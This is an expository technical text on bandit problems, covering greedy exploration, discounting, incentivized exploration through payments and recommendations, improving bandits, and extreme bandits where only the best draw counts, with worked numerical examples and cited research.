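How much a greedy learner misses depends on which options it has. Suppose it has ten long shots, each good with probability p = 0.01. A good one pays 100 in every round, and a bad one never pays anything. The greedy learner drops each long shot that fails, because that one is now known to be worthless and an untried one has mean 1. Within ten rounds it finds a good one if there is one, and from then on it averages the full expected maximum of 9.56. Replacing one long shot with an option that always pays slightly more than 1 hardly changes R, but the greedy learner then takes that option forever and averages about 1.

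Patience sets a second cap. Suppose each round's reward counts delta times as much as the previous round's, for instance because the game ends with probability 1 − delta after every round. If the options are independent, no learner's discounted average can exceed mu/(1 − delta), however large R is:

1. By round t, the learner has tried at most t options, and the one in use is among them. Its quality is at most the sum of the qualities of all the options tried so far.
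2. The learner decides to try an option for the first time before learning anything about it. Each first try therefore adds at most mu to the expected sum, and the expected reward in round t is at most t × mu.
3. Round t has a weight of (1 − delta) × delta^(t−1) in the discounted average. With these weights, t averages 1/(1 − delta).

With only n options, the sum in step 1 has at most n terms. The cap on the discounted average, as a multiple of mu, is then

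(1 − delta^n)/(1 − delta).

This is the same as the formula for the largest R when n options have rewards of at most k times the best mean, with the effective horizon 1/(1 − delta) in place of k. Impatience therefore limits the value of exploration in the same way that a cap on rewards limits the value of foresight. For ten options, exploration can multiply the reward by at most 6.51 at delta = 0.9 and 9.56 at delta = 0.99.

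### A sure reward beside unlimited long shots

Suppose one option always pays 1 per round, and there is an unlimited supply of risky options. Each risky option is good with probability p, in which case it pays just under 1/p in every round. Otherwise it always pays nothing. One trial shows which kind it is. The greedy learner never tries any of the risky options, because each has an expected reward just under 1 per round.

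An explorer tries a new long shot in each round until one pays. Let V be the explorer's expected discounted total. The first trial succeeds with probability p, and the learner then gets 1/p in this and every later round, which is worth (1/p)/(1 − delta). If it fails, the learner is back at the start one round later. So

V = 1/(1 − delta) + (1 − p) × delta × V.

The sure option is worth 1/(1 − delta) in total. Dividing V by this shows that exploring is better by a factor of

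1/(1 − delta(1 − p)).

| Discount factor delta | Effective horizon in rounds | Gain factor, p = 0.01 | Gain factor, p = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.98 | 2.00 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 9.2 | 9.9 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 50 | 91 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 91 | 500 |

As p falls, the factor approaches 1/(1 − delta), so the general cap cannot be lower. The expected maximum is 100 for p = 0.01 and 1,000 for p = 0.001. The explorer gets close to this maximum only if the effective horizon is much longer than 1/p rounds, the average time it takes to find a good long shot.

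Exploring carries a large risk that these averages don't show. When the chance that the game continues is delta = 0.9 and p = 0.01, an explorer finds a good long shot before the game ends only 9.2% of the time, and otherwise gets nothing.

The gain factor is also the long shot's Gittins index, the sure reward per round that would be exactly as attractive as starting to explore the long shot. Like Weitzman's index, it depends only on the option. When options are independent and rewards are discounted, it is optimal to use the option with the highest Gittins index in every round. At delta = 0.9 and p = 0.01, trying a long shot is a mistake only if a sure option gives more than 9.2 per round.

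### Paying people to explore

The person who takes the risk of exploring often isn't the one who benefits. A shopper who buys an unreviewed camera might get a bad one, while later shoppers can read the review. In *Incentivizing exploration*, Frazier, Kempe and colleagues (2014) studied a planner who cares about the rewards from all rounds but relies on a series of people who each want only the best immediate reward. Without incentives, these people behave like one greedy learner. The planner can offer them money to choose a different option.

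The worst cases for the planner are the "diamonds in the rough". *Incentivizing Exploration with Heterogeneous Value of Money* (Han, Kempe and Qiang, 2018) defines them as one option with a constant reward and essentially unlimited others, each of which has a small chance of a very large constant reward and is otherwise worthless. The example above is the case where the means are nearly equal.

Let OPT be the best discounted total that the planner could get by making every choice directly. Frazier and colleagues determined which share rho of OPT the planner can guarantee with total payments of at most b × OPT. The guarantee is possible if

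√b + √(1 − rho) > √delta,

and impossible if the left-hand side is smaller. With no payments, b = 0 and the guaranteed share is 1 − delta, as in the example when p is tiny. A more patient planner therefore has a worse guarantee, because patience raises what exploration could achieve but does not change what greedy people do.

| Guaranteed share of OPT | Payments needed, delta = 0.9 | Payments needed, delta = 0.99 |
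|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.8% of OPT | 8.3% of OPT |
| 75% | 20% | 25% |
| 90% | 40% | 46% |
| 100% | 90% | 99% |

Payments have diminishing returns. At delta = 0.9, spending 5.8% of OPT raises the guarantee from 10% to 50% of OPT. If the planner must deduct the payments from the reward, the best guarantee is about 1 − delta/2 of OPT. At delta = 0.9, that is 55%, with payments of 22.5% of OPT.

Without payments, the worst case is a set of long shots with a mean just under 1, but a tiny payment is enough to make someone try one. With a budget of 5.8% and delta = 0.9, the worst case is a set of very rare long shots with a mean of about 0.30. Each trial requires a payment of 0.70, and the planner can afford to pay only about a quarter of the people. Long shots with a lower mean would require larger payments, but the planner would also lose less by not trying them.

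To achieve the guarantee, the planner flips a biased coin in each round to decide whether to leave the person alone or pay them to follow a good exploration plan. Since this plan advances only in the paid rounds, the planner uses one that is optimal for a smaller discount factor, eta. To bound the resulting loss, Frazier and colleagues proved that the best total at eta is at least ((1 − delta)/(1 − eta))² times the best total at delta. Setting eta = 0 gives the patience cap again, because only the first round then counts and the best total is mu.

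People may also value money differently. A professional photographer, for example, may refuse a discount that would persuade an amateur to try an unknown camera. Han and colleagues show how to set the payments when the planner knows only partly how each person values money, and prove that better information never lowers the guarantee. But the planner must be able to see what people choose. A funding agency may be unable to tell whether a scientist made a discovery by pursuing an ambitious plan or by accident. Han and colleagues prove that payments based only on results cannot make people choose the best option to explore.

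### Exploring by recommendation alone

Some planners can't pay the people they advise but know more than they do. A navigation app, for instance, has traffic reports from thousands of drivers. If it shares all its information, its users behave like a greedy learner and may never try the best option.

Slivkins shows that, with two options whose rewards lie between 0 and 1, the probability that greedy users never try the second option is at least the difference between the two prior means. When someone first tries the second option or the rounds run out, the difference between the posterior means equals, on average, the difference between the prior means. It is zero or negative if someone tries the second option and at most 1 if nobody does, so the probability that nobody does is at least the difference between the prior means. Under mild conditions, regret then grows in proportion to T instead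 of √T.

Suppose an old restaurant is worth 1 per visit with probability 60% and otherwise nothing, while a new one is worth 10 with probability 5% and otherwise nothing. Their means are 0.6 and 0.5, so the first diner chooses the old one. One visit reveals a restaurant's quality, so if a website publishes every result, later diners try the new restaurant only if the old one is bad. In the long run they average 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8, compared with an expected maximum of 1.07.

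Now suppose the website gives each diner a recommendation and nothing else:

1. If the old restaurant is bad, the website sends the second diner to the new one. If the old one is good, it does so with probability just under 2/3.
2. Those two cases are about equally likely, so a diner sent to the new restaurant thinks that the old one is worth slightly less than 0.5. The new one is worth 0.5 on average, so the diner follows the advice. The second diner thus tries the new restaurant almost 80% of the time, instead of 40%. Slivkins proves that no other way of releasing information can achieve more with this diner.
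3. By the third round, the website may have found that the new restaurant is worth 10. The chance of a recommendation for this reason is worth 0.38 to the third diner on average. Sending them there in all the remaining untested cases costs them 0.1, so they are still better off following the advice.

Every diner from the fourth onward can therefore get the full expected maximum. The advice works because diners cannot tell whether the planner is exploring or has found something good, and each discovery lets the planner explore more.

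*Optimal Algorithm for Bayesian Incentive-Compatible Exploration* (Cohen and Mansour, 2019) gives the best recommendation rule for any number of options when one trial reveals an option's quality. In the paper's main case, the option with the highest mean can be worth −1, 0 or 1, and the others are worth −1 or 1. Under the rule, no user explores an option until the quality of every option with a higher mean is known. The rule assigns each option in advance to a randomly chosen user, who explores it if necessary, and never assigns two untested options to the same user. If all the options are worth either −1 or 1, the problem is trivial, because even fully informed users try one option after another until they find a 1. This is why greedy learners did so well with ten identical long shots.

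*The Price of Incentivizing Exploration* (Sellke and Slivkins, 2020) shows that, for independent options under mild conditions, recommendations can make users try option i only if every other option has some chance of turning out worse than option i's mean. The old restaurant meets this condition because it may be worth nothing. A sure reward of 1 doesn't, because it can never turn out worse than the mean of a long shot when that mean is just under 1. No recommendation rule can therefore get anyone to try these long shots, the diamonds in the rough. The first user has no reason to try one, and without a trial the planner never learns anything that could persuade the next user. A tiny payment would be enough to get a user to try one.

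Slivkins describes a general method that explores in a small share of rounds, hidden among honest recommendations. With rewards scaled between 0 and 1, this share must be less than a third of the average amount by which the second option appears better, counting zero when it appears worse. In the restaurant example, the method can explore in fewer than one round in 150. It works for any independent options that users can be persuaded to try, but it is far slower than the rule tailored to the example.

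For independent options, Sellke and Slivkins found a better method in Thompson Sampling, a standard bandit algorithm that chooses each option with the current probability that it is the best. They prove that once the planner has enough results from every option, users have no reason to reject its recommendations. If all the options have the same prior mean, this holds from the first round. Having to persuade users therefore slows learning only in the initial rounds, after which they learn as fast as they would if they obeyed every instruction.

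The initial phase can be very long, however. To be certain that someone tries the option with the lower mean, with two options, the planner needs at least

1 + (difference between the means)/(E[max X_i] − mu)

rounds. This follows from a lower bound by Sellke and Slivkins. Users who try this option must gain from it on average, so the planner can recommend it only if its possible advantage, added up over all the rounds, makes up for the risk that it is worse. The denominator is the value of perfect information. For the restaurants the bound is 1.2 rounds, and the website needed three.

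More typically, the number of rounds grows like a power of the number of options but exponentially with the strength of users' beliefs. If users are confident that one option is better than another, the chance that they are wrong may be tiny. The planner then rarely has an honest reason to recommend the other option, so it can hide little exploration among such recommendations. For a common family of priors, one very familiar option among new ones adds only moderately to the delay, but Sellke and Slivkins prove that two such options can add much more.

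All these results assume that users know the prior, trust the planner to follow its announced rule, and care only about their average reward. Slivkins warns that real people may dislike being singled out for exploration, or may refuse advice that comes without evidence.

### Is the benchmark too demanding?

In the example with unlimited long shots, where p = 0.01 and delta = 0.99, the expected maximum is 100 per round. The best possible learner averages about 50, or about half the benchmark, and self-interested users average 1, with or without recommendations.

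In such cases there are good reasons to use a weaker benchmark, such as OPT, the best that any learner can achieve with the given discount factor. With OPT as the benchmark, impatience no longer counts as a failure to learn. OPT can also be finite when the expected maximum is not. With an unlimited supply of options whose qualities are exponential, the expected maximum is infinite, so Bayesian regret is infinite for every learner and cannot be used to rank them. OPT, however, is at most mu/(1 − delta)² by the patience cap.

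*Bayesian Exploration* (Mansour, Slivkins and colleagues, 2016) uses a weaker standard for recommendations. It compares the planner with the highest expected reward that any rule can achieve in any one round, given that users must want to follow its recommendations. Against this standard, the planner's total loss stays below a constant if an option's reward is the same each time it is used, and grows only like the logarithm of T if the reward varies. No such guarantee holds against the expected maximum, because some options may be impossible to explore.

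However, the weaker standard can hide how much reward people are missing. With the sure 1 and the long shots, no recommendation can persuade anyone to explore, so the standard is 1 and a planner who gets no one to explore has no regret. The expected maximum of 100 shows how much better everyone could do, and therefore how much paying for exploration might be worth. The weaker standard is better for judging the planner's rule, but the expected maximum is better for judging whether to change the conditions the planner works under.

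The expected maximum is also more practical than OPT because it depends only on the distribution of qualities, so it is the same for every discount factor, method and set of incentives. Computing OPT requires finding the best plan, which can be hard even when the options are independent.

### Options that improve with use

A learner can approach the benchmark over many rounds because testing an option takes a negligible share of the time. This fails if options improve as people use them. Ravichandran (2026), in *Algorithmic Approaches to Sequential Decision-Making and Social Epistemology*, gives the examples of a difficult subject to study and a technology that needs investment before it brings a return. In the "improving bandits" model, the reward from each of k options never falls and rises by less and less with each use. The benchmark is the total reward from using the best single option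 in every round.

Suppose there are 100 options and 10,000 rounds. Every option's reward rises by 0.0001 with each use. For 99 of the options, the reward stops rising when it reaches 0.1, after 1,000 uses. For the remaining option, chosen at random, it keeps rising to 1. Used in every round, the best option yields about 5,000 in total and each of the others about 950. An option picked in advance yields about 990 on average, so the ratio of the expected maximum to the best single expected value is about 5.

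Learning adds nothing here, because the best plan is to stick with the first option, as someone choosing in advance would. The learner can recognize the best option only after using it 1,000 times, which takes a tenth of the available time. Testing a second option for that long earns about 50 less than staying with the first at 0.1 per round, and has only about a 1% chance of gaining some 3,150.

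Examples like this show that regret can remain a fixed share of the total no matter how many rounds there are. Researchers therefore measure the loss as the ratio of the best single option's total to the learner's expected total. Ravichandran shows that no method can keep this ratio below the order of √k in the worst case, and gives a randomized method that comes within a factor of log k of this limit.

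Li (2026), in *Prior-Free Competitive Ratios for Improving Bandits*, removes the extra factor with a very simple method:

1. Pick about √k of the options at random.
2. Spend half of the rounds testing them, with equal time for each.
3. Use the one with the highest current reward for the rest of the time.

The sample includes the best option with probability about 1/√k, which accounts for the loss. Li proves that the ratio is below 7√k whenever there are at least 2√k rounds, even if the learner does not know how large the rewards can be. For any number of rounds T, the exact order of the ratio is √k + k/T. The second term matters when there are too few rounds to test even √k options. The learner needs randomness, because testing options in a predictable order can lose a factor of order k.

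Ravichandran considers the worst case too pessimistic for many real problems because its examples are so contrived. The loss is smaller if good options give high rewards early. Suppose the best option's reward after a fraction x of the rounds is at least x^beta times its final level, where beta is between 0 and 1. Given enough rounds, the best possible ratio is then of order k^(beta/(1 + beta)). For 100 options, this is 10 at beta = 1 but only about 4.6 at beta = 1/2. Li shows that a learner can achieve this order without knowing beta or the final level if the rewards have no noise. With noise, a learner who knows neither loses an additional factor that grows slowly with k, but one who knows either can avoid this loss.

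## What changes when only the single best draw counts?

In some searches only the best reward counts, unlike in the bandit problems so far, where every round's reward counts. For example, a planner might run randomized scheduling programs 10,000 times and keep only the shortest schedule. Each run gives a fresh random result, and the planner then decides which program to run next.

Vincent Cicirello and Stephen Smith introduced this as the max k-armed bandit problem in 2005. Carpentier and Valko gave it a second name in *Extreme bandits* (2014). One of their applications is network security, where the aim is to find the computer with the largest burst of traffic.

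Suppose there are K options and n draws. The benchmark is the largest value, over all options i, of

E[largest of n draws from option i].

Someone who knew every distribution could draw all n times from the single option with the highest expected maximum over n draws. Extreme regret is how far the learner's expected maximum falls short of that value.

In the earlier sections, E[max X_i] was the expected largest reward when each option is drawn once. For the new benchmark, we calculate the expected largest of n draws from each option, then take the highest of these values. The earlier formulas still apply, because n draws from one option behave like one draw from each of n identical, independent options. An option's expected largest draw is therefore its mean times its ratio R for n draws.

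### When the best mean is the wrong guide

An option can win by having a high mean or a high R. Suppose one option's rewards are exponential with mean 2, and the other's are Pareto with alpha = 1.5 and mean 1, which makes its smallest possible reward 1/3.

| Number of draws | Expected largest draw, exponential | Expected largest draw, Pareto |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 5.86 | 4.19 |
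| 25 | 7.63 | 7.67 |
| 100 | 10.4 | 19.3 |
| 1,000 | 15.0 | 89.3 |
| 10,000 | 19.6 | 414 |

The exponential option is better for up to 24 draws, after which the Pareto option is better. Someone who draws 1,000 times from the option with the best mean gets about a sixth of the benchmark.

The difference can be far larger. *Max K-armed bandit* (Achab, Clémençon and colleagues, 2017) uses three Pareto options with means of 3.7, 3.5 and 3. The option with the lowest mean has an alpha of 1.5, and its largest reward in 100,000 draws averages about 5,800. The other two have alphas of 15 and 10, and their largest rewards average 7.7 and 11.

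The best option depends on how many draws remain, whereas in an ordinary bandit problem the option with the best mean is best for any number of rounds. *No Regret Bound for Extreme Bandits* (Nishihara, Lopez-Paz and Bottou, 2015) points out a second difference, that a mixture of options can beat any one option used alone. Suppose there are two draws, and each can be either a sure reward of 1 or a gamble with a 25% chance of 2 and otherwise nothing. Taking the sure reward twice gives 1, taking the gamble twice gives 0.875 on average, and taking one of each gives 1.25 on average. The benchmark here is 1, so someone who knew the odds could beat it. It is still hard for a learner to match, because the learner has to find the best option first.

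### Why tails are hard to learn

The draws that decide which option is best are rare. In the table's example, the Pareto option is more likely than the exponential option to exceed a level only if that level is above about 10.3, which either option exceeds about once in 170 draws. Below 10.3, the evidence favors the exponential option, and someone who draws 50 times from each will usually see at most one or two rewards above 10.3.

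When only the best draw counts, evidence about which option is better may come too late to use. *A Simple Distribution-Free Approach to the Max k-Armed Bandit Problem* (Streeter and Smith, 2006) gives an example with two options that nearly always give a reward of 1/2. One gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.1% and the other with probability 0.5%, but the learner does not know which is which. The draws provide almost no evidence about this until a 1 appears, and by then the best reward cannot be improved. With 500 draws, someone who knew the better option would find a 1 with probability 92%. Alternating between the options gives 78%, and picking one at random and staying with it gives 66%.

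Comparing the largest draw from each option is a poor test of which has the heavier tail, even when the tails differ clearly. If two Pareto options have the same minimum and alphas of 1.5 and 2, the lighter-tailed option has the larger maximum about 10% of the time after a thousand draws from each, and about 1% of the time after a million. Baudry, Russac and Kaufmann (2022), in *Efficient Algorithms for Extreme Bandits*, explain that the chance of such a mistake falls only as a power of the number of draws. The exponent is roughly 1 minus the ratio of the larger alpha to the smaller, here −1/3. When a learner compares averages of light-tailed rewards, by contrast, the chance of a mistake falls exponentially.

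### From fitted curves to rising thresholds

Extreme draws are rare, so Cicirello and Smith assumed that rewards follow an extreme-value distribution. Even ordinary draws then help to estimate the whole distribution, including its tail. The assumption is natural if each reward is itself the best of many attempts.

Streeter and Smith checked it on scheduling programs and found that it sometimes fitted well and sometimes badly. In one case, the fitted curve greatly overestimated the chance of very good schedules. They also found that Cicirello and Smith's method usually settled on one option after 10 to 20 draws of each, which is very few for judging a tail.

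Their own method, Threshold Ascent, uses an ordinary bandit method to collect successes rather than fitting a curve. A draw counts as a success if it exceeds a threshold, and the threshold rises whenever 100 draws have exceeded it, so the learner always has a fair number of successes to learn from. This works if the option most likely to exceed a moderately high level is also the most likely to exceed higher ones, which is not true in the exponential and Pareto example.

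Tests of the method used 169 hard scheduling problems, five randomized programs and 10,000 draws per problem. The figures below compare each method's best schedule with the best from a set of stored runs, 10,000 per program.

| Method | Total excess length | Problems with no excess |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold Ascent | 188 | 72% |
| Taking turns | 345 | 56% |
| Best single program | 355 | 68% |
| Cicirello and Smith's method | 609 | 54% |

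Taking turns had a lower total than any single program because different problems suit different programs. Taking turns always gives the right program for each problem a fifth of the 10,000 draws, and 2,000 draws are often enough. Streeter and Smith did not prove a guarantee for Threshold Ascent on this problem.

### ExtremeHunter

Carpentier and Valko made a weaker assumption than Cicirello and Smith. Only the tail has to be close to a power law, so that the chance of exceeding a large x is about C × x^(−alpha), with alpha above 1. The expected largest of n draws is then about (nC)^(1/alpha) × Gamma(1 − 1/alpha). Their algorithm, ExtremeHunter, works as follows:

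1. Draw every option a fixed minimum number of times.
2. Estimate alpha and C for each option. One way to estimate alpha is to count the rewards above some high level and above e times that level. Under a power law the first count is about e^alpha times the second, so the logarithm of their ratio estimates alpha.
3. Shift both estimates by their margins of error in the direction that makes the option look better, and put them into the formula for the expected maximum.
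4. Draw the option with the highest result, update its estimates, and repeat until the n draws run out.

Step 3 makes the learner return to options it has little data on. If such an option turns out to be ordinary, the learner drops it once its margin of error shrinks.

Carpentier and Valko prove that extreme regret becomes negligible relative to the benchmark as n grows. Their learner must know in advance both n and a lower bound on how quickly each tail approaches a pure power law. The second requirement is awkward because an earlier result shows that no one can reliably learn this speed from the draws.

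One test of ExtremeHunter shows when it is worth using. The option with the heaviest tail gave no reward 80% of the time and otherwise gave a Pareto reward with alpha = 1.1. Its mean was 2.2, compared with 3 for a Pareto option with alpha = 1.5, but its expected maximum over 10,000 draws is about 10,500, compared with 1,240 for the other option. ExtremeHunter did best, Threshold Ascent came second, and an ordinary bandit method did worst because it settled on the option with the higher mean. In another test, the option with the heaviest tail also had the highest mean, and the ordinary method found it sooner than ExtremeHunter.

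Achab and colleagues simplified the algorithm to ExtremeETC, which does steps 1 to 3 once and then stays with the winner. It has the same guarantee and needs far less computing. They also showed that if the tails are close enough to pure power laws, extreme regret itself shrinks to zero, not just as a fraction of the benchmark.

The learner loses little by drawing from the wrong options, even though the maximum keeps growing, because one more draw adds only 1/(alpha × n) of the expected maximum. In the paper's test with 100,000 draws, exploration took about 7,000, of which about 4,700 went to the two worse options. Losing those draws lowers the expected maximum of 5,800 by about 3%, or 180. With the same amount of exploration, the loss shrinks like n^(−1/3), so reducing it to 18 would take about a thousand times as many draws in total.

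### Max-Median and QoMax

Two later methods compare tails without estimating alpha. Bhatt, Li and Samorodnitsky (2021) proposed one of them, Max-Median, in *Extreme Bandits using Robust Statistics*. Suppose the least-used option has had 10 draws and another has had 1,000. Max-Median compares the largest of the 10 rewards with the 100th largest of the 1,000, because the second option has had a hundred times as many chances to produce a large reward. The 100th largest is roughly the typical best of ten draws from that option. The learner usually picks the option with the higher figure and occasionally picks one at random.

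In simulations with 5,000 draws and 500 runs, Max-Median chose the best option more often than ExtremeHunter and Threshold Ascent did, whether the rewards were Pareto, exponential or normal. ExtremeHunter chose the best option less than 3% of the time with normal rewards, which violate its assumption.

Max-Median did worse in longer runs. Baudry and colleagues ran 10,000 simulations of 50,000 draws each, with five Pareto options whose alphas ranged from 1.1 to 2.3. In at least a quarter of the runs, Max-Median drew the best option fewer than 35 times, probably because it explores too little. At the recommended setting, it makes only about nine random choices in 50,000 draws, so an option that starts badly may never be tried again. Baudry and colleagues also report a possible mistake in the proof of the method's guarantee.

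Their own method, QoMax (short for "quantile of maxima"), divides an option's draws into batches of equal size, takes the largest reward in each batch, and then takes the median of these maxima. One freak reward affects only one batch, so it hardly moves the median. If the batches are large enough, the chance of ranking two options wrongly falls exponentially with the number of batches. The simplest version explores once and then commits:

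1. Choose a batch size of about ln n and about (ln n)² batches. For n = 50,000 that means 117 batches of 11, or some 1,270 draws per option.
2. Compute the median of the batch maxima for each option.
3. Spend all remaining draws on the option with the highest median.

With five options, exploration takes 13% of the 50,000 draws. A more adaptive version does not require n as an input. It repeatedly compares the most-used option with each other option on equal amounts of data and draws again from any option that wins.

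In the test with five Pareto options, both versions beat all the earlier methods, including ExtremeHunter and ExtremeETC, which were designed for such rewards. The adaptive version drew the best option at least 20,000 times in 99% of runs. But ExtremeHunter and ExtremeETC did best in the test where the heaviest-tailed option usually gives a reward of zero, because knowing the form of the tail helps more there.

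The requirement that batches be "large enough" can be hard to meet. For Pareto options with alphas of 1.5 and 2, three draws per batch are enough. For the exponential and Pareto options in the first table, the Pareto option has the higher median batch maximum only once batches contain about 120 draws, and the recommended batch size reaches 120 only when n is more than 10^51. With n = 50,000, the learner would almost certainly commit to the exponential option and end up with a largest reward of about 105 on average, mostly because of the exploration phase, compared with a benchmark of about 1,210. Comparing the 90th percentile of the batch maxima instead of the median would reduce the necessary batch size to about 19 but make the comparison noisier. Baudry and colleagues recommend the median in most cases but found a higher quantile useful in the hardest of their tests.

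### No method works for every set of tails

Nishihara and colleagues proved that some assumption about the tails is unavoidable. In their setting, the learner seeks the smallest of values between 0 and 1, which is equivalent to seeking the largest reward. They measure a method by how many draws it needs to do as well as n draws from the best single option. They use this measure instead of the difference from the benchmark because, when rewards are capped, that difference shrinks to zero for any method that keeps drawing every option.

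Taking turns needs at most K times as many draws, since every option gets one draw in K. The theorem is that no method can guarantee better for large n. For every method, there are K distributions on which it needs at least about K times as many draws at infinitely many values of n.

The proof uses a sequence of smaller and smaller costs. It assigns each cost at random to one of the K options, which produces that cost with a probability equal to the cost. Otherwise, options give a cost of 1. After the learner finds one of the small costs, only the next one can improve the result. Nothing seen so far shows which option has it, so the learner has to search all K options again. The same search follows each new cost, repeating Streeter and Smith's two-option example without end.

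The construction is extreme. With two options, the first three costs are 1/16, 1/65,536 and about 1/(2 × 10^43), and no real search would reach the third. The theorem rules out a universal guarantee but, as Nishihara and colleagues say, it doesn't show that learning is hopeless in practice.

Learning which option is best is worth most when tails are very heavy, because taking turns among the options then falls furthest short of the benchmark. Taking turns among K options gives the best one a Kth of the draws. If that option has a power-law tail, those draws alone give about K^(−1/alpha) of the benchmark. With five options, that is 58% for alpha = 3 but only 23% for alpha = 1.1. If the best option is exponential, taking turns among five options with 1,000 draws in total gets at least 79%.

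### Assumptions that make learning possible

The theorem doesn't apply to the later guarantees because they exclude cases where the lead keeps changing between options. Carpentier and Valko assume power-law tails, so the option with the smallest alpha eventually takes the lead and keeps it. The guarantee for the simple version of QoMax rests on weaker assumptions and doesn't need a power law. It requires one option whose chance of exceeding x is, for every large enough x, greater than any other option's by at least some fixed factor, plus a mild condition on how fast that option's expected maximum grows. But neither set of assumptions limits how large x must be before the best option takes the lead, so the guarantees concern very long searches and can be uninformative for short ones.

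Rewards with a cap need a different assumption. In *Put CASH on Bandits*, Rezaei Balef, Vernade and Eggensperger (2025) studied the tuning of machine-learning models. Each option is a type of model, each draw tries one combination of settings, and the reward is the resulting performance. They examined 200 draws from each type of model, repeated 32 times, on datasets from four standard benchmarks. The rewards had upper limits and no heavy upper tails. Many were close to the best that the type of model could achieve, so extreme values were common.

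They therefore assume that the chance of a result within a small distance e of an option's upper limit is at least L × e, for some L that is not too small. In their data, L was mostly above 1. Under this assumption, the best of n draws typically falls short of the limit by no more than about 1/(L × n), so the learner quickly finds out how good each option's results can be. In the construction of Nishihara and colleagues, no positive L satisfies the assumption, because the gaps between successive costs are too large.

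Their method, MaxUCB, draws the option with the highest value of

best result so far + (a × ln t / m)²,

where t is the total number of draws, m is the number of draws from that option, and a controls how much the learner explores. In ordinary bandit methods, the bonus for uncertainty shrinks like 1/√m. Here it shrinks like 1/m², because the best of many capped results settles down much faster than an average does. If a is large enough, the number of wasted draws grows roughly like √n × ln n, a shrinking share of the total. How large a must be depends on L and on the gap between the best option and the others, which the learner does not know.

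MaxUCB did better than earlier approaches on all four benchmarks. It would be a poor choice for the Pareto option in the first table, because its bonus soon becomes negligible while each new record averages three times the previous one.
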